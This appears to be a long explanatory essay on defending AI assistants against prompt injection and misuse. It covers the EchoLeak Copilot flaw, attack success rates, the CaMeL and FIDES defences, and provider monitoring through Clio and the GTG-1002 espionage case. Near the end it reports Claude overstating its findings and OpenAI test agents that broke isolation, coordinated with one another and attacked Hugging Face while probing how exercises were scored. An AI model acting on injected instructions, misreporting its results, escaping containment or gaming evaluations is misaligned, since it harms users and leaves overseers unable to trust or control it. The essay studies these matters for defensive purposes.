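In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found a way to make Copilot disclose a user's data to an outsider. They reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, and it became public in June as EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

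*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that could start with an email from someone with no account at the victim's company. The victim didn't have to click on anything, only to use Copilot normally. The data at risk included any emails and internal files that the victim could open and that Copilot drew on for its answer.

Microsoft's injection filter missed the email, the software that removes outside links from answers let one through, and a restriction on which sites the user's program could contact did not stop the data from leaving. The filter was probabilistic, but the other two defences were fixed rules, which guarantee protection only in the cases their programmers covered.

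Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025. Its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), states that the company had fully mitigated the flaw, customers needed to do nothing, and nobody had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages and began to strip certain links and images from incoming text.

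No one has reported that EchoLeak harmed any customers. Reddy and Gujral call it a real-world exploit, which is fair in that it worked on a real product, but only the researchers who found it are known to have used it. Microsoft says nobody else did, which a customer would find hard to check because the attack gave the user no obvious sign and Copilot's logs have sometimes omitted entries.

Reddy and Gujral worked only from public information and didn't reproduce the attack, so their assessment of which defences would have stopped it is theoretical. Their most convincing proposal is for Copilot to answer from internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the user asks for it. An outsider's email, however cleverly written, then couldn't affect an answer about an internal project, but Copilot would sometimes miss a relevant fact in a customer's message.

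After EchoLeak, STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) described another way for an outsider to obtain information through Copilot. Like EchoLeak, this flaw was rated 9.3 and was unexploited. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* followed in 2026, though that flaw may have had nothing to do with injected text. Customers did not need to know much about the cause of either flaw.

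### One attempt or a hundred

A success rate for prompt injection means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic measured a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, one who adjusts to the defence. The article describes that rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

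Real attempts are not independent, and published results show how much this matters. The figures below for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The "calculated" column shows the result of applying the formula to the rate for one attempt.

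| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

(The measured 63% for Opus 4.5 matches the earlier example by coincidence.)

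The measured rates are lower than the calculated ones, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of all tasks are immune and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task, the attacker has succeeded on only about 43% of all tasks. The formula therefore tends to overstate how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Still, they raised the rate for Opus 4.5 from under 5% to 63%.

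The rates also depend on what the agent is doing. The Opus 4.6 figures in the table come from tests in which it operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that the same attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. For the later Opus 4.8, it reports that single attempts in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with added safeguards. Opus 4.8 was probably facing a stronger attacker, so the two coding results don't show that it was more vulnerable.

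Anthropic's comparison for Opus 5 also covers competitors. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. More recent figures come from a public tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched late in 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. The differences are so large that a deployer's choice of model may matter more than its choice of filter.

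Very low attack success rates also call for some caution. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, a true success rate of about 2% would still be plausible. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too well on commonly used robustness tests for the results to reveal much, so OpenAI trained a model to find new attacks.

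Attackers who adapt usually succeed more often than a fixed test suggests. In 2025, researchers used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences. Standard attacks on the defence that the Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers built succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

### Injections on public web pages

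To estimate how many people attempt prompt injection outside laboratories, Google searched for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google then used its Gemini model to classify whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally on its page, and people reviewed the results. A simple search for the phrases mostly found research papers and articles about prompt injection, so a filter could easily produce false positives.

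Google found pranks, instructions for AI systems to add context to their summaries, and attempts to promote a business over its rivals. It also found a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files. Most looked like experiments by individual website owners, and Google thought the destructive commands it examined were unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no total, so this could be a rise from a very small number.

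Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint, which found attempts at payment fraud. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tools. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that contributors to a site, as well as its page authors, can embed instructions.

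Google's scan mostly left out social media and could not include private email, the main worry for Copilot. A targeted attacker would have little reason to publish the attack on an ordinary web page. The scan is therefore decent evidence that crude injections are common enough to find, but weak evidence of how often anyone attacks a particular company's assistant.

### Whether lowering the odds is worth it

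Microsoft argues for layered defences because each layer makes an attack harder, even if none is reliable. Suppose a filter misses one injection in ten, and the model obeys one in twenty of the injections it reads. If the two defences fail independently, only one injection in 200 succeeds. But an attacker can look for wording that gets past both.

The measurements suggest that layered safeguards help less against a persistent attacker. The added safeguards for Opus 4.8 prevented about 70% of successful single attack attempts in coding tasks. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, or by about a quarter. The models and tasks differ, so persistence may not explain the whole gap.

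Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, thinks the industry relies too much on training, filters and system instructions. In The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, he calls these soft limits "an imaginary boundary". Zenity prefers hard technical restrictions, but concedes that they limit what a product can do and says companies often relax them under competitive pressure.

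Bargury is right that a company shouldn't let an agent send confidential files merely because a filter usually catches injections. But an imperfect filter can still help. Most of the injections Google found were crude, and a filter may stop many of those. Failed attempts can also give an attacker away, as David C argued.

Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection can't be solved once and then left alone. So the mail assistant needs filters to reduce the number of injections the model obeys, and a separate rule that stops it from sending the bank statement without the employee's approval.

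## CaMeL: limiting what injected text can do

Requiring the employee to approve every email protects her bank statement, but it means a lot of clicking. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", a Google DeepMind system that lets software settle many of these cases without her. The filters and training described so far lower the odds that a model obeys the stranger's mail. CaMeL is built on the assumption that the model reading the mail may obey it, and it limits what can happen next.

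### Two models and a controller

CaMeL builds on a design that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it in a variable called VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display VAR2. The privileged model receives only the variables' names, not the text of the email or the summary.

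The one exception is when the quarantined model only has to pick a word from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "complaint". The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and show it to the privileged model, because a word from the list can't contain an attacker's instructions.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The quarantined model can still write a message that persuades the user to copy her data to a hostile website.

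### Sending Bob a document

Debenedetti and colleagues found another flaw, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and hostile text in the notes could make it return the attacker's address. The assistant would then follow the plan as intended but send the document to the attacker.

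The two-model pattern protects the control flow (which steps run and in what order) but not the data flow (which values pass from one step to the next). CaMeL is meant to protect both.

In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program before any tool runs. It writes in a restricted version of Python, a language that current models know well. For Bob's document, a simplified program might look like this:

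```
notes    = find_file("meeting notes")
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A special interpreter runs the program line by line and attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two of them. "Sources" records where a value came from, and "Readers" records who may read it. When the program computes a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the new value takes on the sources of both, but only people who may read both may read the result:

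$$S(z) = S(x) \cup S(y), \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

Suppose the employee, Bob and a colleague named Carla can all open the notes, while only the employee and Bob can open the document. (These details are invented.) Somebody has pasted a stranger's email into the notes, along with its hidden instruction. The interpreter would assign these labels:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | notes file | employee, Bob, Carla |
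| `name` | notes file, quarantined model | employee, Bob, Carla |
| `address` | notes file, quarantined model | employee, Bob, Carla |
| `document` | stored document, plus the sources of `name` | employee, Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short Python function that looks at the call, its arguments and their labels. It returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. A policy for attachments could be as simple as this:

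```
def may_send(recipient, attachment):
    if recipient in attachment.readers:
        return allow()
    return deny("recipient may not read this file")
```

The interpreter allows the email if the quarantined model returned Bob's address but blocks it if the model returned the stranger's, because the stranger isn't one of the document's readers. This check doesn't depend on anyone recognising the hidden instruction as an attack.

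Under this policy, hostile text could still make the quarantined model name a different document, and the interpreter would send it if Bob were allowed to read it. Willison describes a stricter policy, under which the assistant sends mail without asking only if the recipient's address is already known and trusted. For any other address, it can ask the user. That would catch more mistakes, but the employee would also have to approve Bob's real address if it appeared only in the notes.

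The separation may also improve privacy. The quarantined model's job is easier than the privileged model's, so a smaller model on the employee's own computer might be able to do it. The company that runs the larger model would then see her request but not her files.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having control-flow integrity if its tool calls follow a plan determined only by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. The paper calls an agent "CaMeL-secure" under a given set of policies if it has control-flow integrity and the system enforces those policies on every tool call.

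This guarantee is strong for the request "summarise my unread mail". The program doesn't need a line that sends mail, and if it has none, nothing the stranger writes can add one, even without a policy. This is as true on the hundredth attempt as on the first, so the earlier arithmetic about persistent attackers doesn't apply. For Bob's document, the program does send mail, so the protection is only as good as the policy and the labels.

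The guarantee also holds only if the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. If the employee pastes the stranger's text into her own request, CaMeL treats that text as hers. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, list jailbreaks and malicious tool descriptions among the attacks that CaMeL and similar designs don't address.

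Some user requests give a document control over the agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a test in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies switched off, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained, and an injection succeeded in two trials. This is arguably not a failure of the design, since the user had asked the agent to follow the file. With policies switched on, CaMeL blocked every attack in those tests but completed far fewer tasks.

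CaMeL also doesn't ensure that the text it handles is true. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) gives the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. The assistant would send the empty summary to the right person, so a rule about recipients wouldn't stop it. CaMeL also wouldn't have helped the finance chief whose assistant recommended a dubious supplier.

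Side channels are another gap. Labels track data that the program copies from one value to another, but an observer can also learn from the agent's behaviour. Suppose the plan is to visit a supplier's website only if an invoice is overdue. The supplier can infer from the visit that the invoice is overdue, although the agent never sent that information. The timing of a call can also reveal information. Costa and colleagues chose not to close this gap completely in their own system, because that would essentially mean banning any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

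### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and, in its original version, 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the tasks as taking place in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. The hostile text appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email. Ordinary software, rather than a model, then checks whether the agent took actions such as sending an email or transferring money.

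Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that their approach "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later tests by other teams support this claim on attacks but show much worse results on ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run in which none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the rival system that the paper introduces, completed 59.

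In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran a larger test with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had at most 12 billion parameters. The table shows averages across the models for four of the setups the researchers compared. In Progent, the agent's own model writes a list of permitted actions. CapLite is the setup the researchers propose.

| Defence | Tasks solved without attacks | Tasks solved under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
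|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped more than 99% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it used over three times as many tokens as an undefended agent and solved less than half as many tasks. Seventeen of the 20 successful attacks were on a single small model.

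Many of the failures happened because the models couldn't write working programs. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a program that the interpreter could execute. The figure was 68% for IBM's Granite 4.2 8B, which returned no code at all in those runs. CaMeL lets the model try to repair a faulty program up to ten times, which explains much of the token use. A bad program in CaMeL is a safe failure because it only leaves the user's task undone, whereas a bad list of permissions in Progent can let an attack through.

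It isn't clear how far better models would solve the problem. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models got larger, but Xu and colleagues found no significant trend across all 15 models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss in completed tasks tended to shrink as the models got better, and was modest for the strongest. I therefore expect a company that uses a leading model to lose fewer completed tasks than the table suggests.

 

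Both tests also come from teams promoting a rival system, although their results broadly agree. Token use varies with the kind of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes a 2026 adaptation of CaMeL for agents that operate a desktop computer. Its figures for 17 tasks work out at about 1.9 times the tokens of an undefended agent.

Even the benchmark's count of successful attacks needs some care to interpret. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. One came from a task that told the agent to make a payment as a document directed. Debenedetti and colleagues had excluded this kind of attack from those they meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the quotation happened to match the text AgentDojo's software was checking for.

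### FIDES: a planner that can look

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before the agent has read any data. This suits a request to send Bob a document, but not a request to complete whatever is due today on a to-do list, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. The program can contain branches, but the model has to write them in advance. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that the right steps depended on the data in 5% of the office tasks, but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks.

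Microsoft's FIDES plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software hides it in a variable, as in Willison's pattern. The planning model can open the variable, but the software then marks everything the model does next as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments.

FIDES also has a compromise for when the planner needs only a little information from untrusted text. Suppose the user asks for a calendar entry if any of her last three emails proposes a meeting. The planner can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and receive the answer directly, because it is too short to contain an instruction. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. An attacker could still get a false meeting into her calendar, but could do little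 else.

In tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent. Hiding the text reduced this to 21 for FIDES with its policy checks off, and turning the checks on reduced it to zero. With the checks on, FIDES solved 59% of the office tasks and 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 75% and 98.8% for the ordinary agent. The gap was smaller with the more capable o1 model.

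Hiding text can also lead the planner to guess. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions, so the model classed one as suspicious only because the amount was large, and changed the password. This counted as a success on the benchmark and broke no policy.

### Policies and approvals

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him deeply nervous. The labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who could read it, but one of them might have shared it with others.

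When a policy doesn't clearly allow an action, the system can ask the user. But people who are asked too often start to approve everything, so an attacker only has to wait for a careless approval, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

Kolluri and colleagues, who also work mostly at Microsoft, think this changes how to compare the designs. An unprotected agent looks much better on AgentDojo because the benchmark lets it act freely. They point out that agents in real products, such as GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, ask for confirmation before consequential actions. The fairer comparison is between agents that need approval for every such action and agents that need it only when a policy check fails.

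The protected agents do better on this measure. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks without asking for approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for its successor, Prudentia. Prudentia gives its planner the policies in advance, so the planner can look for a plan that doesn't break them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 across all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

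This is a good argument against judging CaMeL and FIDES by completed tasks alone. However, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve the right actions and stop the malicious ones, so they counted the questions without measuring the quality of the answers. Prudentia also reduces the number of approvals by letting the user endorse a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten actions, but that endorsement also covers any sentence the user didn't notice.

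### Meta's Rule of Two

A deployer can get some of this protection without labels or an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. It allows an agent at most two of the three in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta broadens the third property to include making changes, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything.

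Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, let it read all mail but give it no access to real private data, or let it read all mail but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The last option would protect the bank statement and is close to what Copilot does in Outlook.

The rule is much easier to apply than CaMeL but cruder, because it restricts a whole session, whereas CaMeL restricts individual values. CaMeL can let an assistant read a stranger's mail and send Bob a document in the same session, as long as the stranger's text doesn't determine where the document goes. CaMeL's policy check is arguably one of the "other reliable checks" that Meta's rule allows for. Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent false statements in the agent's answers, and that a user may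 confirm a warning without reading it.

### Work since CaMeL

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent, but companies now often have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a three-agent system and protected each agent with CaMeL, but an injection in a database still caused the system to email job applicants' details to an outsider. The last agent treated the coordinating agent's message as a request from its own user, although part of that message had come from the database.

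The proposed remedy is for agents to pass instructions and untrusted data to each other separately, with the labels attached. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the new method. Although 0.2% is close to zero, it means that running CaMeL on each agent no longer guarantees protection.

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do an hour of work before a policy blocks the final step. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before it runs. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring a security team's approval before the agent isolates a computer. If the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the model which path through the program is at fault and requests a new version. It has to account for every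 way a loop might run, including some that would never happen, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

CapLite has the model commit to a list of actions, rather than write a program, before it reads any untrusted text. Fixed software then allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other critical detail. This explains the zero in the table above and some of the unfinished tasks. Bob's address appears only in the meeting notes, so CapLite would have to ask the employee to confirm it.

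All these results come from benchmarks, and they don't establish how CaMeL or its successors would perform for paying customers. The products that Kolluri and colleagues describe still rely on asking the user for approval. In Visual Studio Code, for example, GitHub Copilot Chat can use read-only tools without asking, but needs the user's permission for the others.

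## The 2025 espionage campaign: what a provider can find in its records

CaMeL protects an honest user from other people's text, so it can't help when the user is the attacker. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. The company later concluded with high confidence that the users were hackers sponsored by the Chinese state, and named the group GTG-1002. The fullest account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

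The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. During a ten-day investigation, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its filters for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect such attacks earlier.

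The individual requests looked harmless, so a filter that scores one exchange at a time had little evidence of an attack. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained.

### What the logs showed

Anthropic estimates from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for people working by hand. Claude was also reading far more text than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting stolen data rather than explaining things to a person.

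The logs also contained hints about who the users were. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. This is weak evidence by itself, since anyone could follow that schedule, but Klein said Anthropic had other evidence, some of which he couldn't disclose.

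A provider's logs record what the model wrote, which may differ from what happened on the victim's computers. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so Anthropic could not simply count the successes Claude reported.

The 80–90% figure has a similar weakness, because Anthropic can see only what the attackers did with Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. Anthropic's shorter post about the case describes the 80–90% as a share of "the campaign", which is a broader claim than a share of the tactical work and harder to support from one company's logs.

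### Scoring a session

To find a pattern like this, software first has to group related requests. It can sort them by account and time, then look at how many there are, how quickly they arrive and which kinds of task follow one another. A model or a simpler program can then score the whole session.

A session can be suspicious even if every request in it is nearly innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker's account as from anyone else's. One such request raises the odds only to about one in 50,000. If an account makes 20 of them and each counts as independent evidence, the odds become

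$$\frac{1}{99{,}999} \times 2^{20} \approx 10.5,$$

or more than ten to one that the account belongs to an attacker.

Real requests aren't independent, though. A security tester hired by a company to attack its own network might make all 20 in an afternoon, just as the toxicologist keeps setting off a weapons filter. A person should therefore review the session before anyone bans the account.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a process of this kind. Leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity, try to work out who is behind it and ban the accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it had found through automated safeguards and investigations. We can't calculate from that number what share of the misuse Anthropic caught.

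Linking requests by account also fails when the account holder is a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole several API keys, the secret codes that a company's software uses to reach a model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a log, those requests would appear to come from the key's rightful owner until somebody noticed that the account's activity had changed.

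### Clio: summarising conversations without reading each one

Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts, and no provider has enough staff to read millions of conversations a day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for finding patterns across conversations.

A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software converts each summary $i$ into a list of numbers $v_i$, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups them with a standard method called k-means, which looks for $k$ central points $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that make

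$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert v_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. In other words, each summary should be close to the centre of some group. A model then writes a title and description for each group, and an analyst can browse the groups without opening the conversations.

In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. When staff looked into the accounts, they found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. Clio also helped Anthropic find people who were reselling access to Claude without permission.

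Stored conversations can also reveal a filter's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where its ratings disagreed with Anthropic's filters. The filters had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct, so it would miss any mistake the model and the filters shared.

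Clio costs an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. On 19,476 artificial conversations it assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But the categories were ordinary topics, so this result doesn't measure how well Clio detects misuse. Clio is also unsuited to finding a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues add that it can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic's 2026 finding of no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that there was none.

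For general research, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts, and a model removes any description that includes private information. Tamkin and colleagues do not claim that these steps guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies the extraction of private information from such summaries. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns both steps off, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts and then read flagged conversations. Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not ban anyone automatically based on Clio's groups alone.

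### Two weeks of access

A session monitor can interrupt an attack if it runs during the session and can suspend the account. Reviewing stored requests afterwards can lead to a ban, a warning to the victims or a better filter, but it can't bring back stolen data.

SANS, a security training organisation, reports that Anthropic detected GTG-1002 within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. SANS considers this fast for such a complex case, and it may well be, but the attackers still had up to two weeks to try to break into their targets.

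Human reviewers are slow compared with an agent. An account sending two requests per second makes 1,200 requests in the ten minutes a reviewer spends on an alert. But the attack also had slow stages. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude worked on a sequence of tasks for one to four hours. A reviewer who responded within ten minutes could have stopped most of that sequence. Automatic suspension would be faster, but it would also cut off legitimate security testers.

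### Requests that leave no log

Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic doesn't retain their requests. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio's safety investigations exclude certain accounts, including trusted organisations with such agreements. A hospital or law firm may have good reason to want such an agreement, since data that the provider never stores can't leak from its archive. But the provider then can't search those customers' past requests for a pattern it has only just learned to recognise, though a filter can still check requests as they arrive.

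A provider can also monitor only its own service. An attacker who divides the work among several companies' models leaves each company with only part of the record. If the attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private computers, the model's developer has no log and no account to ban. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for state hackers to use Claude when they could have built something in-house, and that she suspected they wanted to be seen.

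If so, the case may be unusual, and providers' reports may miss the attackers who most want to stay hidden. But Anthropic's 2026 report describes state hackers, criminals and lone individuals who used Claude in much the same way as GTG-1002, so many attackers evidently still think using a commercial model is worth the risk of detection.

### What outsiders could check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the address of an attacker's server or the hash of a malicious file, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. He said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack, but pointed out that readers still didn't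 know which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often people had to step in.

Klein replied, also in CyberScoop, that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. This answers part of Beaumont's complaint, because those organisations could look for the attackers. It doesn't help a company without such an agreement, or a reader who wants to check the published account. The case studies in Anthropic's 2026 report include sections for indicators of compromise.

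Even a full list of indicators would not have answered Easterly's questions. A victim could use it to confirm an intrusion, but nobody could calculate how much of the work Claude had done without the requests sent to it.

Anthropic's post originally claimed that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. An expert might have found the first figure implausible, but only someone with access to the logs could have counted the requests. SANS was still repeating the wrong figure after a congressional hearing in December.

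### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This time, outsiders read the records. Two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

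OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

METR could learn much more from these records than a reader could learn about GTG-1002 from Anthropic's report. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR concluded from the recorded reasoning that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercises were scored. A list of tool calls would probably not have shown that goal.

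The investigators also checked the transcripts against the message board. They took a random sample of 100 messages, looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This kind of comparison can help show whether a provider has handed over everything relevant, although it can't reveal an event that is missing from both sets of records.

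OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI ran a simpler, broader search and invited the team back to read the resulting 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but METR had no power to insist on it.

On 6 July, while fixing a security problem, OpenAI replaced the system the agents had been using to communicate, and this erased their earlier messages. METR saw one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing.

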